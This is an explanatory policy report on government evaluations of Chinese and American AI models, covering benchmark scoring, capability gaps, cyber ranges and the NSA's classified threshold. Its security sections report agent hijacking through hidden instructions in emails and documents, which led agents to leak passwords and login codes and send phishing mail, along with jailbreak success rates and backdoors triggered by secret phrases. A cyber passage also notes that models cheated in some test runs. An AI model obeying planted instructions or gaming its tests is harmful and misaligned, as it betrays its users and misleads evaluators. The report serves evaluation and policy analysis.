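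The series began on September 30, 2025, with three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek: R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that CAISI compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance. The public performance benchmarks covered software engineering, general knowledge and competition mathematics, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek*, and CAISI added tests of its own. The best American model beat V3.1, the strongest of the three DeepSeek models, on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and cyber. NIST did not express the gap in months.

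In December 2025, CAISI published results for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI had released the month before. CAISI reused eight benchmarks from its earlier evaluation of DeepSeek models, so the scores could be compared. On SWE-Bench Verified, DeepSeek's R1 had solved 25% of the tasks and V3.1 had solved 55%, a large gain within a single year. K2 Thinking solved 56%. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on V3.1, and again did not estimate how many months it trailed leading U.S. models.

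K2 Thinking's modest improvement varied across benchmarks. It beat V3.1 by 14 percentage points on one cyber test, CVE-Bench, but tied with it at 40% on another, Cybench. It scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on one mathematics set (93% against 92%) but little more than half as high on Cybench. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, the models scored almost the same, with R1 at 87.5% and GPT-5 at 89.8%. Someone could therefore have called K2 Thinking either a jump or a failure by picking a benchmark that supported the claim.

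Chance also makes capability jumps harder to identify. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from February 2026, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the much larger set of similar questions that testers could have asked. An agency looking for a jump in ability usually cares about accuracy on the larger set, which is more uncertain because a different selection of questions would have given a different score. NIST found pairs of models that differed significantly on the benchmark questions but not on the larger set.

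### One scale for many tests

Psychologists met the same problem with school exams, where a mark depends on both the student and the paper. They developed item response theory, which, as *AI Measurement Science* explains, separates true ability from the difficulty of the test. In its common two-parameter form, the chance that a model solves a task is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ (theta) is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. When θ equals b, the model has an even chance. Take a task with b = 1 and a = 1. A model with θ = 2 solves it 73% of the time, and a model with θ = 0 solves it 27% of the time. If a is 2 instead, the same two models score 88% and 12%.

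CAISI uses a simplified form of this method. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) gave the parameter *a* the same value for every task, leaving only ability and difficulty to estimate. CAISI chose this version because it is simple and predicts results well. The drawback is that a confusingly written task has as much influence as a good one in the same benchmark.

Nobody knows the abilities or the difficulties in advance, so a computer finds the values that best fit the whole table of successes and failures. Asking experts to rate each task's difficulty would be simpler but probably less accurate. When NIST analysed 22 models' results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, it found that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models.

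The method can also compare models that took different tests, as long as enough other models took both. This matters because benchmarks become too easy for newer models. V4 was tested on nine benchmarks, but the chart comparing it with its predecessors uses results from 35 models and 16 benchmarks. CAISI weighted five subject areas equally, and the benchmarks within each area equally, so that three mathematics tests would not count three times as much as one cyber test.

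The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model solved, and the combined score in the last row.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 (partly estimated) |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software bugs) | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
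| FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79 | 63 | no result | 46 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| Combined score | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

The combined scores work like chess ratings. A lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a given task, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. GPT-5.5 leads V4 by 460 points (2.65 units of θ), which means about 14 times the odds. By this formula, GPT-5.5 should have a 93% chance of solving a task that V4 solves half the time, a 61% chance on one that V4 solves 10% of the time, and a 99% chance on one that V4 solves 90% of the time.

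The same difference in ability can appear as a gap of 51 percentage points on one task and 9 on another. The effect is most extreme on the mathematics tests, where all four models scored 90% or more. This left almost no room for a stronger model to score higher, so an agency that relied on those tests would miss a jump in capability.

### From points to months

CAISI plots models' combined scores against their release dates and fits a straight line through the American models that set a new record when they came out. A Chinese model's lag is the time between when that line passed its score and when the model was released. For V4 this was about eight months, which put it level with GPT-5.

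CAISI did not state the slope of the line, but the published figures allow a rough estimate. If GPT-5.5 was close to the line in April 2026, a gap of 460 points over eight months means American models were gaining about 58 points a month. At that rate, the published margin of error on V4's score, 28 points either way, equals only about half a month of progress, so most of the uncertainty in the eight-month figure must come from the position of the line and the choice of tests.

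A gap in months also depends on how fast the leader is improving. If American models had been gaining 92 points a month, the same 460-point gap would be five months. A shrinking gap in months can therefore mean either that China is catching up or that American progress has sped up, and only a comparison of the scores can show which.

The slope can also be used to check for a jump. Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, scored 999. GPT-5.5, which CAISI had tested by May 1, scored 261 points higher. A slope of 58 points a month predicts a gain of about 170 over three months, so GPT-5.5 looks like a jump. This is weak evidence, because Opus 4.6 may have been below the trend line at release and the 58-point estimate depends on GPT-5.5's own score.

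A proper test for a capability jump needs to allow for the ordinary scatter of models around the trend line. The shaded band in CAISI's charts is narrower than that scatter because it shows only where the line itself could plausibly run, so a new model can fall outside the band without being unusual. CAISI starts the line with OpenAI's o1 because frontier models began to support reasoning at that point. That is reasonable, but it makes one past jump part of the trend. A line that started earlier would probably be flatter, and recent models would look more exceptional against it.

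A single scale of overall ability can hide a jump in one skill. Claude Mythos Preview, the model that changed the administration's position in the spring, scored 57% on ExploitBench, in which models build attacks on the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, while GPT-5.5 scored 41%. But GPT-5.5 led 71% to 66% on the hacking puzzles of CTF-Archive-Diamond, and their scores on PortBench were almost equal. Officials who looked only at overall ability could have taken Mythos for a modest advance. By July CAISI was fitting a separate scale for cyber tasks, which makes this kind of jump easier to see.

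### The evaluations of summer 2026

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. CAISI judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at the time, with overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. Its cyber abilities were close to those of Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Based on these release dates, GLM-5.2 was about six months behind GPT-5.2 overall and four months behind Opus 4.6 in cyber.

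The individual scores give little support for reading this as a fast recovery from V4's eight-month lag. GLM-5.2 solved 75% of SWE-Bench Verified to V4's 74%, and scored 42% on PortBench to V4's 44%. Its clearest gain was on the hacking puzzles, where CAISI had only partial results for V4. Matching a model to its nearest American equivalent is also a cruder way to measure the lag than reading it from a trend line, because the choice of equivalent shifts the result by weeks or months.

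Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed on July 16. The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI tested it together and published their findings a week later, shortly before Moonshot's target date for releasing the parameters. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only cyber capabilities, and the way Moonshot hosted the model limited the number of tests. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models.

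K3 came only a month after GLM-5.2 and was clearly better at these tasks, but the testers could not place it precisely on the trend. Its combined score was based only on ExploitBench's 41 tasks, so the margin of error was wider than for other models. A model's score on the same benchmark can also vary between assessments. CAISI had put GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench earlier in July, with a margin of 0.9, but the joint assessment gave 24% without explaining the change.

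ABC News reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and no later evaluation of a Chinese model has appeared.

| Model and date of results | American models compared | Tests | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | 19 benchmarks | None given in months |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | 8 benchmarks, plus censorship | None given in months |
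| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | 9 benchmarks | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | 9 benchmarks, plus security and safeguards | About 6 months overall and 4 in cyber, from release dates |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | The most cyber-capable American models | ExploitBench and one simulated network | None given in months |

### Security findings

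CAISI also tests how easily an outsider can make a model act against its user or comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. Models' resistance to these attacks has not improved in step with their capabilities.

In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the agent reads while working for someone else. In the September 2025 tests, agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of DeepSeek's three models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on their users' passwords. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that, in the full evaluation, R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models.

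GLM-5.2 did much better. CAISI tried 31 published attacks through emails, calendar entries and documents, and none of them hijacked the model. When an automated system searched for new attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the American closed ones. These results can't be compared directly with the earlier figure of 12 times worse, because the 2025 tests used the public AgentDojo framework and the 2026 tests used a private benchmark that CAISI built.

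Tests in 2025 showed a similar contrast with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 malicious cyber requests even under a jailbreak, and jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused when CAISI asked it to develop working exploits step by step without mentioning a malicious purpose. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't prevent this kind of work either. GLM-5.2 also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail.

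These refusal rates matter less for open-weight models than for closed ones, because anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can remove its refusals. For this reason, CAISI describes its figures as a lower bound on possible misuse.

The censorship tests measure how often a model repeats Chinese Communist Party positions. In September 2025, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading party narratives as the American models. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when CAISI asked in Chinese and 7% in English, so an American company that checked the model only in English would have missed most of the problem.

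In a joint report dated November 20, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that the behaviour and security of Chinese models can differ from those of other models in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. For example, a benchmark would not reveal a backdoor that responds only to a secret phrase unless a tester happened to use that phrase.

### Signals from outside the tests

Agencies can check CAISI's numbers against private indices such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, from late November 2026, cites an Epoch analysis that put GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. CAISI found similar gaps between earlier pairs of models. The agreement is reassuring, but the measures are not fully independent because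 such indices tend to use many of the same public benchmarks.

The company Artificial Analysis publishes another index, on which Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 in November and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. The company had changed its method in the preceding weeks, and some of the benchmarks it added were harder for Chinese models, so part of any apparent change since the summer comes from the new method.

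Rankings are even worse for spotting a jump, because a model's rank also depends on how other models score. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the same index in July and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). It fell because newer American models had overtaken it.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Hours are easier to picture than index points, but once a model can finish the longest tasks in the set, the result is only a minimum. The simulated network in the Kimi K3 assessment has the same limit. An expert would need about 20 hours to complete it, and the two best models had already completed it in six and seven of ten attempts, so a much stronger model could add only three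 or four more successes.

The British institute's part in that assessment also makes the findings harder to dismiss as American politics, because a second government shared the testing and put its name to the results.

All of these measures need a working model, but intelligence on foreign developers can give an earlier warning and can explain a result afterwards. On September 8, 2026, the FBI, the NSA and CISA said that Chinese developers had taken capabilities from advanced American models through "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation. If so, part of China's progress depends on continued access to those models and could slow when American companies block it. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reported that Z.ai has delayed releases because it could not get enough advanced chips. The House report includes one annex on Z.ai's links with the Chinese military's cyber force and another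 that is classified, so Congress has at least some information that benchmarks cannot provide.

The lapsed reporting requirement for American developers could have served a similar purpose by giving testers months to prepare for a model from an unusually large training run. It provided no information about training inside China.

### NIST's evaluation platform

A basic weakness of public benchmarks is that developers can train on the questions, deliberately or by accident. To avoid this, another part of NIST, the Technology Test and Evaluation Division, started the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) in July 2026. Under the programme, which NIST (2026) announced on July 27, outside organisations supply unpublished data and a task, developers submit models, and NIST runs the tests in a closed environment. The data providers learn how leading models do on their problem, and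 the developers learn how their models compare with others without getting the data.

NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* describes a voluntary testing programme and gives August as the start of testing. The first three tasks, in which models analyse images from quantum science, genomics and public safety, have little to do with national security. The programme opened with results from only one model. In its road map, NIST (2026) plans to expand the programme in four phases to hundreds of tasks, with a public leaderboard that gives the uncertainty of each score. It would test models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows.

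According to the road map, NIST also wants the platform to handle sensitive but unclassified government data. A utility or federal agency could then test models on its own systems without publishing the details, which would help spot a jump in a skill that no public benchmark covers. AITE is currently a small pilot, and a queue would not suit a review that must finish in 30 days.

### Whether the comparisons are fair

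The result depends largely on the choice of benchmarks. V4 was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old, on the tests that DeepSeek selected for its own report, but level with a model eight months old on CAISI's tests. Most of that difference comes from three benchmarks that DeepSeek had not used: ARC-AGI-2, PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond. CAISI built the last two, and PortBench is secret, so DeepSeek cannot check whether it is a fair test.

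CAISI responds that it committed to the whole set before it saw any results. Keeping questions secret also prevents developers from training on them. The best evidence for CAISI's position comes from ARC-AGI-2, which a private foundation built and keeps partly secret. V4 scored 46% on it, compared with 63% for Opus 4.6. These scores don't prove that DeepSeek trained on the public tests. V4 may be better at the kinds of problems in those tests, and distilling an American model's answers might produce the same pattern.

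An evaluation can also be out of date by the time it is published. DeepSeek released V3.2 in the same week as the September 2025 report, so the report assessed the company on a model it had just replaced. Some lag is unavoidable when an evaluation takes weeks. The joint test of Kimi K3 was published seven days after the model's release, but it covered far less.

For the safeguard tests, CAISI ran the American models with all the filters that paying customers get and the Chinese models without any added filters, which is how most people would run a downloaded model. The results do not show how safe GLM-5.2 is on Z.ai's own service or when another company runs it with added filters, and CAISI says that tests on hosted versions could give different results.

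The sharpest complaint concerns politics. Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and Lutnick introduced the first results by claiming that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The release described the exercise as a comparison with "adversary AI", a label that South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) repeated. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported that Representative Darin LaHood, a Republican, hoped CAISI's report would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. A finding that DeepSeek was ahead would have been very awkward for the Commerce Department, which published the results.

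The 2025 press release had a political framing, but CAISI's later evaluations make it hard to argue that it tailored its results to fit that framing. In 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, with GPT-5-mini 35% cheaper on average than the best DeepSeek model. In May 2026 it reported that DeepSeek's V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks it could compare, by as much as 53%. Two months later it praised GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking.

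A more basic doubt is whether the gap between US and Chinese models deserves so much attention. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations have consistently shown Chinese models behind, yet many people in Washington still believe China is catching up or about to win. No one Qian asked there could say how large a lead would be enough. More precise measurements will not settle that question, because it depends on how much risk people will accept.

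The size of the lead is also a poor guide to danger, because a model that trails the best American models can still threaten companies with weak defences. Kimi K3 was well behind those models in July, but it completed the whole simulated network attack in one of its ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. The simulation had no active defenders, so real networks would be harder to attack.

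## Testing for cyber capability

The simulated network that Kimi K3 broke into is an example of the hardest kind of cyber test. Testers also ask models questions about computer security, set them self-contained hacking puzzles, and have them look for flaws in real software. Each method has its own blind spots, and the more realistic ones take longer and cost more. The NSA's classified test may combine several of them, but the government hasn't said which. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) provides the best public guide to what such tests can measure, because it publishes results for named American models.

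### Questions and puzzles

The easiest way to test a model's cyber capability is to ask it knowledge questions, such as what a particular programming mistake would let an attacker do. A model that does badly is unlikely to be much help to an attacker, but one that does well may still be unable to carry out an attack. AISI began with chat-based tests like these in 2023 and moved on to harder ones as models improved, according to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

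In a capture-the-flag puzzle, the model has to exploit a weakness in a small computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". Scoring is simple because the model either produces the flag or doesn't. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI has 70 such tasks at four levels of difficulty, covering skills such as cryptography and attacks on websites. Success at the second-lowest level, apprentice, rose from under 9% in 2023 to about 50% in 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. No model could complete any expert-level tasks before April 2025, but a year later Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them.

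The institute also uses puzzle results to estimate a time horizon like METR's, but for tasks that a model completes 80% of the time instead of half. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes of an expert's work. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, or slightly less than tripling in a year. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or nearly a sixfold increase in a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

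By that point the puzzles were too easy to show how far ahead the two models were. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time, even though AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, models succeeded so often that AISI couldn't calculate a time horizon.

Puzzles also differ from real attacks in ways that harder puzzles would not fix. The designer has built a solution into each puzzle, and the model can rely on there being one. Ghanem (2025) adds in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that puzzles are too simple and poorly represent real defenders' monitoring. Scores can also mislead because models sometimes break the rules. Five frontier models did so in 8% to 14% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

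### Flaws in real software

Real software may not contain any flaws for a model to find. Testers can use old versions with known flaws and count how many the model misses, but its training data may describe those flaws. They can also have the model search current software, where any flaw it finds is new, but nobody knows how many it missed.

The security company XBOW tested Mythos Preview with a team of ten experts. The model missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it could also read the source code, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. After finding a flaw, an attacker must still turn it into a working exploit, which is the step ExploitBench measures.

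In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner told a Senate hearing that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, and attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA. An unnamed official gave a narrower account in the Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The official said Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours during an exercise with intelligence agencies, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time.

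The official's version is more believable because it describes specifically what the model did, while Warner relayed someone else's remark in one sentence. Neither account gives the number of systems or how much access the model had at the start, and the NSA declined to comment. This appears to be the only cyber result from 2026 that anyone has publicly attributed to the agency, and it is too vague to compare with results from other models.

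### Simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated network that the model must attack, moving from one part to the next. AISI's "The Last Ones", the range used for Kimi K3, has about 20 computers in four sections. The attack takes 32 steps and ends with stealing data from a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones.

Small weaknesses compound over a long chain of steps. A model with a 95% chance of completing each step and no chance to retry would finish all 32 only 19% of the time (0.95^32). At 98% per step, it would finish 52% of the time. Real models can go back and try again, so this is only a rough picture, but it explains why a modest improvement in reliability can look like a sudden jump on a cyber range.

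| Range | Model | Results published | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial control system) | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 |
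| Zero Energy (hardened company network) | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. The rise from three completed runs to six in May is weak evidence of progress by itself. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time. The Cooling Tower result is stronger evidence, because the first version had got stuck in the office-computer part of that range and never finished it.

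The May results also support testing a model close to its release, because Anthropic had improved Mythos Preview without releasing a new model. In April, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt and found that the model's performance was still improving when it reached the limit.

Neither of the older ranges had active defenders, and their designers had built in a route to the goal. AISI therefore spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the American security company SpecterOps and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Zero Energy has separate systems for office work, administration and research, with stronger security controls and no built-in route. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had done best on The Last Ones in July, never solved it. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*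 (2026).

Luck is unlikely to explain twelve successes in twelve attempts, because a model with a true success rate below 78% would manage that less than 5% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives a figure of just over five hours, which is probably GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run.

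However, AISI made a mistake in setting up the range. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the models had no passwords but started with more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether the models could have broken in from outside. The next version of the range will test starting positions both inside and outside the network.

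The institute calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". This is reasonable for the models' skill, since better tools, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results. But the findings don't set a minimum for the danger to a typical company, because the test conditions favoured the models. Besides the mistaken starting point, the institute had disabled the models' safeguards and one of the network's Windows protections, and nobody was watching for intruders. Peter Haigh, a senior NCSC official, warned that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but added that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*).

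Separate tests by the security firm Irregular suggest that the absence of defenders matters a great deal. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on Irregular's tests of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On avoiding detection, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also reports no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". This doesn't necessarily contradict the British result, because "hardened" has no agreed definition and the two organisations tested different systems.

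### When the model is the target

Models can also be the targets of attacks, which the tests described so far don't measure. In a 2025 evaluation, CAISI found that hidden instructions hijacked agents based on DeepSeek's models far more often than agents based on American models. CAISI had built some of the evaluation's benchmarks with universities and other federal agencies, according to NIST.

A hijacked agent could be more useful to an attacker than a model that has to break in. The agent may already have its user's passwords and permission to be on the network, while the Astra models started Zero Energy without passwords. An outsider who hijacks an agent also gains its hacking skills, so good hijacking tests become more important as scores on the other cyber tests rise.

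The order's definition of a covered frontier model considers only "advanced cyber capabilities", not resistance to hijacking. A model with mediocre hacking skills would not qualify, even if anyone could turn it against its user. Agencies can still test for this weakness in other settings, such as under CAISI's agreements or before the military adopts a system.

### The classified threshold

Section 3(a) of Executive Order 14409 is the basis for the classified cyber benchmark and the threshold for a covered frontier model. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA share the work and are to give their assessments to developers and researchers "as appropriate".

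The order then gives "such a determination" to the NSA director, who must consult the head of CISA and the other officials it names but doesn't need their agreement. The Federal Register wording leaves some doubt about what he determines, because the preceding sentence is about setting the threshold. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) describes his job as deciding which models meet the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists interprets the order as giving him authority over the threshold itself as well.

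Consultation is more useful if the people consulted know the model. According to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026), the NSA and CAISI had access to Mythos Preview in April, before the order, but CISA did not. The order leaves out CAISI.

The public knows what the benchmark covers, which agencies are responsible for it and who makes the final decision, but not what the tasks are, how large a budget the models get, whether testers remove safeguards, what the threshold is or which models have crossed it. The Congressional Research Service found in July that even the division of the technical work was unclear. In late August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that the agency wanted "access to all the models", but named no participating companies. Defense One pointed out that his remarks did not establish that the programme was fully running.

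CAISI's public results fill little of this gap because its published cyber scores come from evaluations of Chinese models, with American models included for comparison. On June 26, Republican Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026)). CAISI still published assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, so the reported instruction either did not cover Chinese models or took effect later.

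Which models qualify depends heavily on the threshold. Going by the British results, if a model had to finish The Last Ones only once, Mythos Preview would have qualified in April, GPT-5.5 by May and Kimi K3 in July. Only the two Astra models would have qualified so far if the threshold were solving Zero Energy. Either rule would also need a fixed budget and starting position, because otherwise the same model could pass one month and fail the next.

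More models also cross a fixed threshold as time passes. AISI found in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to The Decoder. The seven-month figure comes from cyber ranges and rests on fewer tests. If that lag holds, an open-weight model could match GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, around April 2027. But the framework excludes open-weight models. On the day the White House told developers about the exclusion, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross called open source "vital" to American AI and said he wanted the rest of the world to adopt it (Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026)).

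The agencies could instead set a relative threshold based on uplift. More than 100 security experts made a similar point in June, when they asked the government to lift its restrictions on Anthropic because the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", the Associated Press reported. Epoch AI describes a related argument from sceptics, who note that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of benchmarks and that its launch caused no catastrophe.

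The comparison with GPT-5.5 is a fair reason to doubt that Mythos was exceptional. The lack of a catastrophe is weaker evidence, because GPT-5.5's safeguards may have prevented misuse and a few months is a short time. A relative threshold would miss dangerous models if several developers reached that level at about the same time, because none of their models would stand out enough to qualify.

### One agency as author and judge

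Mingyan Liu of the Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch errors. The order gives the Treasury and CISA a role in writing the standard, so the NSA does not formally control it alone. But neither has the NSA's experience breaking into networks, and they would probably not overrule it on a technical question.

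Developers also complain that they can't refuse the label, even if they decline to hand over their models. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute made this point in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), describing the benchmark as one "you can't see or contest". The order supports him on both points. The benchmark is classified, officials need to share assessments only where they see fit, and a closing clause says that the order creates no right anyone can enforce in court.

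The label has no direct legal consequences, which limits the harm. But the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* warns that the voluntary arrangements could become a standard of care, the level of caution courts expect when deciding whether a company was negligent. A developer that skipped the review might then find it harder to defend itself in court after an attack.

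Liu proposes bringing in federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These organisations work mainly for the government under long-term agreements that restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI companies. They already have secure buildings and staff who know the subject. Under her plan, the Defense Department would choose the assessors and the government agencies would still make the final decision.

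This would work well for finding technical mistakes. It would do less to check the NSA's power, since the assessors would depend on the department the agency belongs to. Liu accepts that another layer of review would take time and money. The centres could avoid most of the delay by checking the benchmark in advance, instead of repeating every test within the 30-day window.

Keeping the tasks secret stops developers from training models on them. Realistic tasks might also reveal which weaknesses the NSA knows about and how its own hackers work. If the exact threshold were public, a developer could tune a model to score just below it.

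The case for a single decision-maker is mostly practical. Someone has to decide within weeks, and the agencies had already disagreed about who should do the work. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that spy agencies and the Commerce Department were at odds in May over who should evaluate models. Giving the decision to the NSA, the agency that knows most about hacking, settled part of that dispute. Even Senator Budd, who wanted CAISI to keep publishing, praised the NSA's "world-class" expertise.

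The NSA has also been trying out Mythos for its own purposes, according to New York Times reporting cited by Defense One. It is using the model to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. An agency that wants early access to powerful hacking tools has a reason to set the threshold low. It could also prefer that few outside partners get a model that would help them fix flaws the agency hopes to exploit. There is no public evidence that either interest has affected a decision, but the secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check.

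The government could make much of the process public without exposing the tasks. OpenAI describes its "Critical" cyber threshold in two sentences, and the government could publish a similar definition and its testing conditions. AISI went further with Zero Energy and disclosed the mistake that had put the models too far inside the network. A similar mistake in the NSA's test could wrongly put a model over the threshold, and the developer might never find out why.

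## Testing for biological, chemical and nuclear risks

Testers cannot release a pathogen or set off a bomb to see whether a model's advice would work, so they rely on substitutes, such as expert exam questions or a beginner's success at harmless laboratory work. Hacking can be tested more directly. To find out whether a model could break into a hardened network, the British institute built one and let the model attack it.

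Secrecy also makes testing harder. Much of what a nuclear weapons designer knows is classified, so a company cannot grade a model's answers without information it is not allowed to hold. Biology is far more open, but success in the laboratory depends heavily on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people gain by watching and doing. Someone may therefore be unable to carry out a procedure even when a model describes it correctly.

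The risk also depends on whose abilities a model improves. Participants in a workshop held by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) thought that general-purpose models could spread biological knowledge to more people, some of them malicious. Specialised design tools, which work with genetic sequences or proteins, might extend what skilled scientists can do. Testing whether a model helps beginners is relevant to the spread of knowledge but reveals almost nothing about how much it would help a state weapons programme.

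### Expert questions

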